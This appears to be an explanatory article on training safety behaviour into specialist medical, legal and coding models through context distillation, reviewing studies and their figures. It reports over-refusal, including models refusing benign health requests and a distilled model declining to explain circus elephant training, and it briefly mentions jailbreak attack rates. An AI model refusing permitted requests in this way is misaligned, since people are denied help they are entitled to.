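# Distilling alignment into medical, legal and coding models without runtime prompts

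## Why put alignment into a specialist model's weights

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train their general conversational models to refuse harmful requests, admit uncertainty and follow the company's rules. A specialist model is a language model trained further for one field, here medicine, law or software. Distilling alignment into a specialist model means training it to behave as carefully as a good general model does, so that its care doesn't depend on instructions sent with every question.

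### From general model to specialist

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections, and a weight is a number that sets the strength of one connection. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, a training algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, until its performance improves. After training, the weights stop changing, and what the model writes depends only on them, the text currently in front of it, and some randomness in the choice of tokens. A developer who wants the model itself to behave in a certain way therefore has to shape either the weights or the text.

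A developer first pretrains a model on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but has no settled habit of helping people or declining to. Post-training teaches it these habits. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, training rewards the answers that people prefer. The goal is alignment, which *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) defines as being helpful, honest and harmless. Honesty here includes calibration, so a model that claims 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. Safeguards are the part of this trained behaviour that prevents harm, namely refusal, caution, referral to a professional and admission of uncertainty.

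Developers make specialist models in three main ways. One is continued pretraining, which resumes the first stage of training on text from one field, such as clinical guidelines, case law or code repositories. This gives the model facts and vocabulary but few examples of how to treat a worried person, so a developer who starts from a base model should not expect this training to produce safeguards.

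Domain fine-tuning, the further training of a general model on data from one field, is usually cheaper than training a specialist model from scratch. The data typically pair questions with good answers. Sets of exam questions, contract summaries or bug fixes are mostly harmless-only data, meaning they contain no harmful requests and no refusals. Training on such data doesn't reward the model for keeping its safeguards, and only experiments can show whether they survive.

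The remaining route is distillation, which trains a student model to reproduce what a teacher model does. The student can copy the teacher's written answers or its probabilities for each next token. The probabilities carry more information because they also show which other tokens were likely. Researchers measure the remaining gap between student and teacher with KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. The teacher is usually the larger and stronger model, but the two can also start from the same weights.

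Training every weight of a large model takes a lot of hardware, so many developers use LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA keeps the original weights fixed, trains only two thin matrices, and adds their product to a weight matrix. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million weights. Two thin matrices of rank 32 have about 262,000 in total, or 1.6% of that. Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 406*, a worked example of distillation for programmers, uses LoRA at rank 32 on a model with four billion weights.

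### What aligned behaviour looks like in each field

Someone who asks a medical model how much paracetamol is toxic may be a nurse, a parent who has just found an open bottle, or a person thinking of suicide. Refusing to answer would fail the parent, and giving only a number could do terrible harm to the person thinking of suicide. The model should give the limits on the label, ask how much was taken and when, and tell anyone who may have taken too much to contact a poison centre or go to an emergency department without waiting for symptoms. If the message hints at self-harm, the model should address that first.

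Even everyday questions about medication doses are hard for current models. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents 230 questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen, each labelled yes, no or ambiguous. One person asks whether to take another 500 mg because the first 500 mg did not work. The right label is ambiguous because the person doesn't say when they took the first dose. Eight models wrongly approved between 14.0% and 60.5% of the prohibited doses. GPT-5.6-terra was among the more careful, with 14.9%, and it recognised 78.6% of the ambiguous cases, but it approved only 51.4% of the doses that the label allowed.

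The legal case looks simpler. A man going through a divorce asks how to hide savings from the court. The model should decline to help him hide them, but it can still explain what he must disclose, what property the law may let him keep, and why he needs a lawyer before he moves anything. If he asks instead which assets the law protects from creditors, the model should answer.

In software, the person asking often means no harm. For example, a programmer might ask for a function that looks up a customer by name and builds the database query by pasting the typed name straight into the command. An attacker could then type part of a command in place of a name, and the database would run it. The model should write the function with a parameterised query, which keeps the typed text separate from the command, and explain why in a sentence. Refusing would be absurd, and a student model that had learned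 only to refuse would get this case wrong, along with most of the medical one.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a training method based on this point. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to choose between a direct answer, a safe completion (general guidance without the dangerous detail) and a refusal that offers alternatives. OpenAI's earlier method trained models only to comply or refuse, and it went wrong when a request's purpose was unclear.

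Over-refusal is the refusal of a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer asking how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. *Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on harmless health requests written to resemble harmful ones. On the hardest thousand, GPT-5 refused 66.8%. That figure overstates how often a patient would be refused, because the hardest set includes only requests that at least ten of the models had refused. A low refusal rate can simply mean that a model answers everything badly. Meditron-7B, a medical model, refused only 6.9% but gave a safe and useful answer less than 10% of the time.

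Researchers therefore need at least two numbers, the over-refusal rate and the attack success rate. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model does not refuse, whether or not the tester used a trick. To grade longer answers, researchers often use a judge model, which is a language model that marks another model's work. Judge models can overestimate how well a model followed instructions. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites an experiment by Harada and colleagues in which models received ten instructions at once. A judge model rated 65.7% of the answers as obeying all ten, but a program that checked the same thing found that only 21.3% did.

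### The case for and against a runtime prompt

The easiest way to make a specialist model careful is to write the rules down and send them with every query. This runtime prompt is usually a system prompt, a block of instructions that the operator places before the user's message. It needs no training, but the model has to process it every time. Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) note in *Learning by Distilling Context* that instructions and written-out reasoning can be more than ten times as long as the input. Thinking Machines' example uses about 245 words of rules for naming the language of a single sentence.

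For safety, control over the prompt matters more than cost. Whoever runs the model decides what text goes before the user's question. If a developer publishes the weights, a clinic's software contractor can leave out the safety instructions, by accident or to save money, and another company can replace them with its own. Rules trained into the weights come with every copy of the model. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to remove those rules, but that takes more effort than deleting instructions from a prompt.

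Prompts also become less reliable as they add more rules. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write short essays that followed 10 to 160 rules about length, required words and forbidden words. Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed every rule in 94% of its essays when there were 10 rules, in 24% when there were 40, and in none when there were 80. With 80 rules, the other four models also obeyed every rule in none or almost none of their essays.

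This sounds worse than it is. The measure is all-or-nothing, so a model that obeyed each rule 95% of the time, independently, would get all 80 right less than 2% of the time. The rules also concerned wording rather than safety, and real prompts have fewer of them. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) reports an average of 5.1 guardrails, or rules of conduct, in prompts from two public collections. Still, with only 10 rules in force, the weakest of Eliav's models broke at least one in 41% of its essays, which is worrying if one of the ten is about children's doses.

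Long conversations also make it harder for models to follow instructions. In one experiment that Kutomanov reviews, the share of requirements that three models met fell from 0.81 at the first turn to 0.64 at the twentieth. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share by 22.3 points on average, so part of the difficulty was finding rules scattered through the dialogue. A model doesn't have to find a trained rule in the dialogue, but whether it follows trained rules more reliably needs separate testing.

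Better instructions do not always improve a model's answers. When Kousar and colleagues added a checklist to the prompt, telling models to check the dose, the timing and whether any information was missing, the models approved fewer prohibited doses, but their overall accuracy sometimes fell. Adding a sheet of drug facts raised accuracy but could make the models overlook missing information.

However, a prompt has two large advantages, since people can read it and can change it in a minute. A hospital's safety officer can check the rules in a prompt line by line, but nobody can read rules from billions of weights, so an auditor has to infer them from tests. If a regulator lowers a maximum dose, the operator edits one line of the prompt, whereas the owner of a distilled model has to produce new training data, train again and repeat the safety tests. Distillation also copies the teacher's mistakes.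 In Thinking Machines' example, the teacher mistook Turkish for English and Urdu for Arabic, and the student made the same two errors on new sentences.

Some developers trust neither prompts nor weights to produce refusals. *Aletheia* (2026) describes an offline diagnostic aid for clinics with few resources, in which ordinary code screens the clinician's text before it reaches the model. The screen blocks five kinds of request, including those about children's doses and lethal doses, and it acts only when the text contains both a word that marks a request and a word that marks a hazard. It made no errors on 21 test inputs, but that is a small test, and a list of words will miss a dangerous question in unexpected phrasing. The design is based on the argument that a refusal in code is predictable and survives a change of model. That argument counts against trained refusals as much as prompted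 ones. The weights seem like the best place for behaviour that no word list can capture and that nobody expects to revise, such as asking when the patient took the last dose.

### Where context distillation came from

Askell and colleagues at Anthropic began with a prompt containing fourteen invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, between a person and a polite, accurate assistant. Two of the researchers wrote it without tuning it to any test. The prompt improved the models' behaviour but filled more than half of their 8,192-token window, the most text they could process at once.

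Fine-tuning on the conversations would also have freed the space they took up in the prompt, but it has a different effect from prompting. A model given the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt will predict 64, but a model fine-tuned on that list will not predict 64 from an empty prompt. "A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" introduced context distillation to reproduce the effect of a prompt without keeping it in the context. A frozen copy of the model, with the prompt in place, serves as the teacher. The student never sees the prompt and learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on ordinary text from a large corpus. The term now covers any distillation in which the teacher sees a prompt or policy that the student does not.

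The student did about as well as the prompted model on toxicity and many of the other tests. Human raters preferred the prompted version about 53% of the time, which the authors treat as weak evidence of a small loss. The prompt also improved the models' choices on questions about harm, even though none of the fourteen conversations in it showed the assistant turning down a dangerous request. This is an early hint that models can learn safeguards from examples that never show them, but the evidence is limited. The authors wrote the harm test themselves, it had only about fifty comparisons, and the models only had to favour the better response.

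Snell and colleagues extended the method to instructions and step-by-step reasoning. In one experiment, the teacher received a task description with four examples, while the student received only the input. The student's score on Rouge-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer, rose from 9.0 to 34.7. The teacher scored 43.4 but needed about eleven times as many tokens. In another experiment, the teacher wrote out its steps for sums of up to eight digits, and the student trained only on the final answers. The student's accuracy without writing out any steps rose from 0% to about 95%.

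The researchers also tested whether a second round of distillation could overwrite the first. The student learned to link four code numbers to four tasks, then the researchers shuffled the numbers and distilled again. The student reached 70% accuracy with the right number. But when each number came only with text from its own task, the student still scored 61% with the wrong number, because it had learned to recognise the kind of text and largely ignored the number. Mixing the texts cut accuracy with the wrong number to 16%. A student model trained for medicine could similarly learn to be careful with questions that read like exam cases but not with the same questions typed as text messages.

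Large developers now use the technique. For GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues showed a reasoning model the safety policy with each request, recorded its reasoning and answer, and trained on both with the policy removed. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), Ye, Dong and colleagues at Microsoft Research combined context distillation with on-policy distillation, in which the student model writes the training answers and the teacher model scores each token. A prompt written for medical questions raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on a medical exam set from 68.4% to 72.2%. After distillation, the model scored 76.7% without the prompt. The researchers also distilled a "safety" prompt, but its task was to classify text from collections of tweets and hate speech, so neither test measured whether a model refuses a dangerous request or admits that it does not know.

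## What a distillation loss does and does not teach

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from what its trainer wants. In distillation, the loss measures the gap between the student's probabilities and the teacher's. Distillation directly teaches a specialist model only the caution that shows up in that gap, though the model may end up careful for other reasons.

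### The context-distillation loss

Call the original model p₀, the prompt C and a piece of text X. With the prompt in front of it, the original model gives the text a probability p₀(X|C), where the bar means "given". The student has weights θ, sees no prompt, and gives the same text a probability pθ(X). The two should agree. For any one text, their disagreement is log p₀(X|C) − log pθ(X), which is positive when the student finds the text less likely than the teacher does. Averaging this over all texts, each weighted by the teacher's probability, gives the KL divergence, and so the loss that Askell and colleagues minimised:

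L(θ) = KL(p₀(X|C) || pθ(X))

Nobody can sum over all possible texts, but a language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for each token given the tokens before it. The logarithm turns that product into a sum, so the loss splits into one KL divergence per position, which compares the teacher's and student's next-token probabilities. The teacher's probabilities don't change during training, so lowering the loss amounts to raising the student's log-probability for the tokens that the teacher expects. Strictly, the texts should come from the prompted teacher. Askell and colleagues took them from a large corpus, so they compared the two models on text that neither had written.

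Each training example was a passage of text preceded by the prompt and a marker for the start of a user's turn. Half the passages came from pretraining data and half from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. The teacher, a model with 52 billion parameters (weights), read each example once, and its fifty highest log-probabilities at each position were saved. The student then read the passages without the prompt, and neither model generated any text. At each training step, a program compared the student's probabilities with the saved ones, counting all tokens outside the teacher's top fifty as a single category, and adjusted the student's weights slightly to reduce the difference.

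In later versions, the prompted teacher usually writes an answer to each request, and the student trains on those answers. *Doc-to-LoRA*, by Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), uses many requests for each prompt because a student trained on only one request is likely to overfit to it. They name safety prompts as prime candidates for this treatment.

### Letting the student write the answers

A deployed student continues its own text, which may look unlike anything in its training data. This mismatch is called exposure bias. Suppose the student opens its reply to a question about overdoses with "The usual fatal amount is". The prompted teacher would hardly ever write those words, so a training set of the teacher's answers contains no example of how to recover from them. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) points out that an early error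 can cascade in this way. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) cites a result from imitation learning in which a small error rate ε on the expert's own path can, in the worst case, lead to a total error that grows like εT² over T steps, so doubling the length of an answer could quadruple the total error.

On-policy distillation addresses exposure bias. Ye and colleagues minimise this loss:

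L(θ) = average over x and y of (1/|y|) Σₜ KL(πθ(·|x, y₍<t₎) || πT(·|C, x, y₍<t₎))

Here x is a request, y is an answer the student generated for it, and |y| is the answer's length in tokens. The sum runs over positions t, and y₍<t₎ is the part of the answer before position t. The student's distribution over the next token is πθ(·|…), and the teacher's is πT(·|…). Only the teacher's input includes C. The student's distribution now comes first inside the KL, so this is a reverse KL, weighted by the student's probabilities. The loss of Askell and colleagues is a forward KL, weighted by the teacher's.

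A training step starts with 128 requests. The student answers each one without the prompt, in at most 512 tokens when the researchers distil a system prompt. The teacher then reads the prompt, the request and the student's answer, and gives its own next-token probabilities at every position. A program computes the reverse KL at each position, using only the tokens that the student ranks highest, averages the results and updates the student. In the version by Agarwal and colleagues, the update treats the sampled answers as fixed text, which keeps training stable and limits the computation needed. *MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) also adjusts the student's probabilities for early tokens according to its disagreement with the teacher later in the answer. This favoured short answers so strongly that students could end up writing nothing, so the researchers had to correct for length.

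Student-written answers can be paired with either reverse or forward KL. Agarwal and colleagues used both and found that the best choice depends on the task. The teacher's predictions can also be less reliable on text it didn't write. Song and Zheng report that in mathematical reasoning, a fixed teacher became less accurate as the student-written text it had to continue grew longer. A careful teacher might likewise do worse when it has to continue a student's half-written list of lethal doses.

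### A request with two possible answers

Suppose a person asks a medical model for a lethal dose and the model can only refuse or comply. The prompted teacher refuses with probability 0.95 and the student with probability 0.20. The forward KL is

0.95 × ln(0.95/0.20) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.80) = 1.480 − 0.139 ≈ 1.34 nats

and the reverse KL is

0.20 × ln(0.20/0.95) + 0.80 × ln(0.80/0.05) = −0.312 + 2.218 ≈ 1.91 nats.

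The forward figure is large because the student seldom gives the refusal that the teacher nearly always gives, and the reverse figure is large because the student usually complies, which the teacher almost never does.

The size of a loss matters less than its push on the student, which is the rate at which the loss falls as the student's log-odds of refusing rise. A negative push makes the student refuse less. The table gives the size and the push for the same teacher and four possible students.

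| Student refuses | Forward KL (nats) | Forward push | Reverse KL (nats) | Reverse push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of the time | 6.36 | 0.949 | 2.98 | 0.010 |
| 20% | 1.34 | 0.750 | 1.91 | 0.693 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 99.9% | 0.15 | −0.049 | 0.05 | −0.004 |

For the student that refuses 20% of the time, forward and reverse KL have nearly the same effect. One step of size 1 on the log-odds would raise its refusals to about 35% under forward KL and 33% under reverse KL. But for a student that almost never refuses, the gradient from reverse KL is nearly a hundred times smaller than the one from forward KL, because reverse KL weights each answer by how often the student gives it, and this student practically never gives a refusal. Reverse KL also does little to correct a student that refuses everything. Both losses reach zero only when the student refuses as often as the teacher, so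 neither rewards refusal as such.

Some on-policy methods make the problem worse by scoring only the token the student wrote. Song and Zheng explain that when such an update suppresses a token, it raises the others in proportion to the probability the student already gives them. Suppose the student would open with "Sure" 70% of the time, "Yes" 29.9% and "I can't" 0.1%. Suppressing "Sure" then raises the score of "Yes" 299 times as much as that of "I can't". Comparing the teacher's and student's full lists of probabilities avoids this, but comparing only the student's top few tokens may leave out the refusal. AOPD, one remedy in the survey, adds the teacher's most probable tokens to the comparison wherever the teacher does not favour the student's choice.

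### Students too small to copy the teacher

With enough capacity and perfect training, forward and reverse KL both produce a student that matches the teacher exactly. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that these conditions rarely hold for language models. A small student can't match the teacher everywhere, and its errors depend on which of the two losses it was trained with.

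*E²-OPSD* (2026) attributes the difference between forward and reverse KL to the terms that can grow without limit in each. Forward KL becomes very large when the student gives almost no probability to something the teacher might write, so the student has to cover all the teacher's answers. Reverse KL becomes very large when the student writes something to which the teacher gives almost no probability, so the student can leave out some of the teacher's answers as long as it writes ones the teacher finds likely.

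Gu and colleagues illustrate this by fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with more than one peak. If the teacher distribution has two equal peaks at −3 and +3, each with a standard deviation of 1, the best forward fit is centred between them at 0, with a standard deviation of about 3.2. At 0, its density is about 28 times the teacher's. The best reverse fit sits close to one peak and misses the other.

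For a medical model, an answer that falls between two of the teacher's usual answers could be dangerous. Suppose a person asks about a large dose of paracetamol. The teacher sometimes sends them straight to a poison centre, and sometimes gives the limit on the label and then asks how much they took and when. A small student trained to cover both answers might give the limit and then stop. A student trained with reverse KL is more likely to learn one complete answer.

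Training on reverse KL may also drop a safeguard that the teacher uses only occasionally. If the teacher asks about self-harm in 10% of its answers, a student that never asks but otherwise matches the teacher has a reverse KL of only ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11 nats, although its forward KL is infinite. *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) warns that reverse KL may concentrate too narrowly when the teacher is uncertain, which is when a medical model most needs several possible replies.

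Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) chose reverse KL for safety training in *PolicyAlign* because they cared more about keeping probability away from answers that break the policy than about covering every good answer. That seems right for a student that already refuses some of the time, but less convincing for behaviour the student lacks. Song and Zheng's survey gives some reason for doubt, because in its synthetic experiments forward KL was better at teaching new facts, regardless of who had written the training text. Training the student on text it had written itself helped more with carrying out several steps correctly. Whether safeguards behave more like facts or procedures is an open question, and the answer may well vary between safeguards.

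### Requests that never appear in training

Both losses are averages over the requests in the training set, so a request outside that set does not affect either loss, however the student would respond to it.

Three legal models could train only on contract summaries, reach a loss of zero by summarising contracts exactly as the teacher does, and still respond differently when someone asks how to hide savings from a divorce court. One might decline and explain what the person must disclose. Another might give instructions. The third might refuse, and also refuse to say which assets the law protects from creditors. A developer could get any of the three, because the loss doesn't determine how a model generalises, meaning how it extends what it has learned to new inputs. That depends on the starting weights, the data and the details of training.

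A familiar test may not reveal such differences. In Snell and colleagues' experiment with shuffled code numbers, students trained on the two mixes of text scored almost the same with the right number but far apart with the wrong one.

Even a training set that includes risky requests may contain very few. Ye and colleagues trained on 6,400 requests, in 50 steps of 128. If 1% of such a set needed a safeguard, only about 64 examples would teach it, and 28% of the steps would include none. Those 64 would have to cover children's doses, self-harm, drug interactions and every other risk. A type of request that makes up one in 10,000 would be more likely than not to be missing.

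The developer might not notice from the loss that the student differs from the teacher on risky requests. Suppose the gap on those requests is 1.91 nats, all of it at the token where a 200-token answer turns towards refusing or complying. Averaged over the answer's length and over a training set with 1% risky requests, that gap adds about 0.0001 nats to the loss. Song and Zheng describe a similar failure in tool use. A shortened list of tokens kept almost all of the teacher's probability but left out the token that starts a tool call. Putting it back reduced mistaken calls, but the model did somewhat worse on the calls it should have made.

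The number of requests can also understate coverage. An on-policy student keeps writing new answers as it changes, so one request can put it in many different situations. In one mathematical experiment in the same survey, training on a single problem worked nearly as well as training on the full set. This is encouraging for skills that many problems share, but less so for a safeguard that only certain requests call for, because a student can write a thousand different answers to a question about contract dates without encountering the subject of hidden assets.

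Wu and colleagues deliberately add risky requests by generating ones that violate the policy and keeping those where the policy changes the model's answer most. Training on risky requests doesn't guarantee a safer student, however. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that students became less safe after training on safe refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini, although attacks on o1-mini itself succeeded only 3.1% of the time. Those students copied finished answers, which don't show how the teacher decided to refuse. A better score after distillation is also weak evidence that the student learned the teacher's good behaviour. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that random controls often matched or beat the gains in loss and accuracy that people credit to the teacher,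 and that students picked up the teacher's errors more than its correct behaviour.

The coverage argument shows that a student can reach a low loss on harmless data without having the safeguard, so we can't infer the safeguard from that loss. It does not show that training removes the safeguard, or that a student can't acquire one from harmless text. The results of Askell and colleagues hint that a student sometimes can.

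### Where the student starts

The risk from a gap in coverage depends on the student's starting weights. Suppose a developer distils medical knowledge into a chat model that already refuses dangerous requests. Training may weaken those refusals by accident, because the same weights serve many behaviours, and teaching the model to answer clinical questions more directly may also change how it answers dangerous ones. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, found that distillation on harmless data weakened refusals, by amounts that varied with the model and the format of the training text. Including risky requests that the student already handles well can help preserve its refusals, provided that the teacher handles those requests the same way. They add almost nothing to the loss at first, but the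 loss rises if training starts to make the student's answers to them worse.

A base model without settled safeguards is a harder case, because there is nothing to preserve. If the data contain no risky requests, any refusal has to come from generalisation. If the data do contain risky requests, the student still has to assign refusals enough probability for reverse KL to reinforce them. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a favourable version. The teacher had learned safety during pretraining, from web text that other researchers had rewritten to be safer or turned into refusals. The student, a model of the same size with ordinary pretraining, wrote answers to prompts from that safety data, and the teacher scored each token.

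Later fine-tuning raised this student's attack success rate by 5.00 percentage points, compared with 11.58 for a model that had received only the usual safety training. The student also kept much more general ability than its teacher, averaging 48.20% on general tests against the teacher's 27.42%. The result is promising, but it is stronger evidence of how well safeguards last than of whether distillation alone can create them, because all the models in the comparison also went through the usual safety training.

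In the standard form of context distillation, teacher and student start from the same weights, but only the teacher sees the prompt. Where the prompt doesn't change the prediction for the next token, the loss and its gradient are zero from the start. For example, a safety prompt may barely change how a model summarises a contract. Training on a thousand contract summaries would then teach the student almost nothing about the prompt, though it would help keep the student's summaries unchanged. A prompt that changes the model's tone everywhere also affects ordinary text, which may partly explain why Askell and colleagues saw an improvement without training on refusals.

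When a teacher and student share weights, the student can also acquire traits that are not visible in the data. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) describes students that picked up a modified teacher's traits from text unrelated to those traits. This case can overlap with one of the others, as when a hospital distils a safety prompt into the chat model it already uses. That is probably the easiest arrangement. One theoretical analysis that Song and Zheng review guarantees that a student can recover its teacher's behaviour, but only when the two are close and have the same parameterisation. A developer who distils a large general model into a small coding model of a different design has no such guarantee.

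## Experiments that train written rules into the weights

A hospital that wants its chat model to follow a code of medical ethics already has the code in writing, but is less likely to have thousands of good answers to dangerous questions to train it on. Wu and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba, built PolicyAlign (June 2026) for developers in this position. The method needs a written policy, a strong language model to invent requests, and the model the developer wants to change, which serves as both teacher and student.

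### From a professional code to a training set

The researchers lightly rewrote four published documents in the style of system prompts. The medical policy came from the American Medical Association's Principles of Medical Ethics, the legal one from the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, and the financial one from the code of the CFA Institute, a body for investment professionals. For general safety, they used a list of generative-AI risks from NIST, the US standards institute.

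Professional bodies wrote these codes for people, so they only partly suit a chat model. The legal rules cover reasonable fees, which a chat model doesn't charge. The medical principles cover competence, compassion and confidentiality but set no maximum dose, so a model that followed them perfectly would still need to get its facts about paracetamol from another source.

In the first step, a strong model such as GPT-5.4 reads the policy and writes requests that would break it, varying the type of violation, its severity and the wording. Nobody checks these requests by hand, so some are trivial and the student already refuses others.

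The second step ranks them. For each request x, the teacher writes an answer y_T with the policy in front of it, and the student writes an answer y_S without it. The student, still without the policy, then assigns a probability to both answers, and the score is

s(x) = (1/|y_S|) log pθ(y_S|x) − (1/|y_T|) log pθ(y_T|x)

where |y| is an answer's length in tokens. Suppose the student gives its own answer an average log-probability of −0.4 per token and gives the teacher's answer −1.9. The score is 1.5, so a typical token of the teacher's answer is about 4.5 times less likely. A request that the student already refuses might score 0.1. PolicyAlign keeps the requests with the highest scores.

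The score can't distinguish a safer answer from one in an unfamiliar style. It also averages over the whole answer, so it can miss a small change that matters. If the policy changed one number in a 200-token answer about dosage, and the student gave the new number a probability 400 times lower than that of its original number, the score would be only about 0.03.

The last stage is on-policy distillation with the reverse KL loss, computed over the student's 256 most likely tokens. Training takes 50 steps for the general policy and 100 for each professional one, with 128 requests per step. After each step, the teacher's weights become a mix of 99% their old values and 1% the student's, so the original weights still make up about 37% of the teacher after 100 steps. When Ye and colleagues tried a teacher that changed as fast as the student, training sometimes diverged, and a small Qwen model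 scored 50.0% on medical questions, compared with 56.8% with a frozen teacher.

Training a model with seven billion weights took about 10 GPU-hours. A hospital could afford to repeat that whenever its policy changed.

### What PolicyAlign changed

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a general chat model, with the general safety policy. Attack success is the average over four sets of harmful requests. Compliance is the share of safe requests with unsafe-looking wording that the model answered. General ability is the average of three tests of knowledge, science and mathematics.

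| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Attack success (%) | Compliance (%) | General ability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.5 | 94.4 | 43.8 |
| Policy as a runtime prompt | 19.3 | 85.2 | 44.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers | 8.0 | 81.6 | 38.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with a policy-based reward | 7.5 | 82.0 | 43.6 |
| PolicyAlign | 7.0 | 88.8 | 44.6 |

The original model already refused nearly all the plainly harmful requests. Almost all the improvement was on two sets of jailbreaks, which are requests disguised to get past a model's refusals. The attack success rate fell from 62.3% to 12.4% on one set and from 61.0% to 15.4% on the other.

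PolicyAlign reduced attack success far more than the runtime prompt did, but only slightly more than the other training methods. Its advantage was clearer in avoiding side effects. For example, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the model's score on the mathematics test by 13 points, while PolicyAlign did not lower it.

Much of the improvement seems to come from the ranking step. Without it, on-policy distillation did worse on these tests than ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers. When Wu and colleagues chose requests at random, with the same training budget, the two sets of jailbreaks succeeded 25.9% and 28.0% of the time, compared with 13.7% and 17.8% after fine-tuning.

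The runtime prompt also worked much better in a larger model. In Qwen2.5-14B it cut average attack success from 23.9% to 7.5%, while PolicyAlign reached 3.0%. PolicyAlign's advantage over the prompt was 12.3 points in the smaller model and 4.5 in the larger one. If that trend continues, resistance to jailbreaks will become a weaker reason for moving rules into the weights, though the risk that someone deletes the prompt will remain.

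A student can end up safer than the prompted model it copies. One possible reason is that PolicyAlign's teacher improves along with the student. That can't be the whole explanation, because *EOPSA* (2026), a related method, kept the teacher fixed, and its students, two small Qwen3 models, still made 137% and 103% of their teacher's gains in safety. Perhaps a prompted model reliably refuses plain violations but fails to apply the policy when a request is long and disguised. A student trained on the plain cases could then learn to refuse the disguised ones too. Neither study isolates this effect.

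The student also refused fewer safe requests than the prompted model did. The difference was largest in Llama-3.2-3B, which complied with 92.0% of safe requests originally, 68.8% with the prompt and 90.0% after PolicyAlign. The training data contained only harmful requests, which helped here because the student was never trained on the teacher's needless refusals of safe ones.

### Medicine, law and finance

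The researchers used only Qwen2.5-7B for the professional policies. GPT-4o scored the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. On a set of unsafe legal requests, the average score fell from 3.94 to 2.08, and the model still answered 98.5% of the safe legal requests. The average also fell from 4.29 to 2.21 on financial requests from the same collection, and from 1.75 to 1.10 on MedSafetyBench, a set of harmful medical requests.

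The model kept most of its professional knowledge after PolicyAlign training. Its score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 58.9% to 57.3%, compared with 46.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. The last figure may be a copying error, because to four digits (45.95) it is identical to the fine-tuned model's score on a general knowledge test. But the pattern was similar in finance, where ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on questions about company accounts from 42.0% to 35.3% and PolicyAlign left it unchanged.

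An average of 2.08 on the legal test is still worrying. If the judge had given every answer either a 1 or a 5, that average would mean that 27% of the answers got a 5, the most harmful rating. The medical score looks much better, but it started close to the bottom of the scale. MedSafetyBench also defines medical harm using the American Medical Association's principles, which were the training policy too. A good score is therefore better evidence that the model absorbed those principles than that it would handle a risk they leave out.

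Each test used a single message, so none showed what the model does when a patient asks about doses and mentions suicide five messages later. For specialist models, the choice of starting model matters even more. PolicyAlign added a professional code to Qwen2.5-7B, a general chat model with its refusals intact, with little loss of knowledge. A model already trained for months on clinical text may respond differently, and retraining one is a separate problem.

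The study did not test coding, and the method would need some changes to work there. PolicyAlign trains on requests that break a policy, but in the customer-lookup example the request is harmless and only the code can be dangerous. A developer would have to generate harmless requests that tend to produce insecure code, then check that the policy-guided teacher writes safer programs.

### Short, safe and less helpful

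Compliance rates show whether a model answered, but little about the quality of its answer. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a very similar experiment and compared answer quality before and after training. They used Qwen3-VL-4B, which reads images as well as text. The teacher received a written constitution that sorts requests by risk, and the student learned from the teacher through on-policy distillation with reverse KL.

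Safety improved a great deal, with the score on one test of hidden hazards rising from 68.6% to 99.5%. But a judge comparing answers for helpfulness preferred the trained model's to the original's only 25% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The trained model's answers had become shorter and more alike. When asked how circuses train elephants, the original model described the methods and explained why animal welfare groups condemn them. The trained model said it couldn't help, criticised the practice and offered to suggest sanctuaries.

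Wen and colleagues trace the problem to the teacher. When given the constitution, the teacher wrote shorter and more cautious answers, and reverse KL then concentrated the student on the most typical of them. Adding forward KL wherever the teacher was uncertain raised the helpfulness figure back to 45.9%, but the safety figure on the same test dropped to 50.8%, almost no better than the original model. Their own method fine-tunes the teacher on a mixture of constitution-guided answers and fuller ordinary ones before distilling it. They report that this improved both safety and helpfulness over the alternatives in three models.

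It is hard to say how far this undermines PolicyAlign, because the models, policies and training data all differ, and Wu and colleagues found no collapse in compliance. But a model could answer every safe request in their test with two guarded sentences and still get full marks. A medical model that answered a worried parent that way would not be helpful enough, and MedQA wouldn't reveal the problem because its exam questions only check which option the model picks.

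### A medical prompt that teaches exam answers

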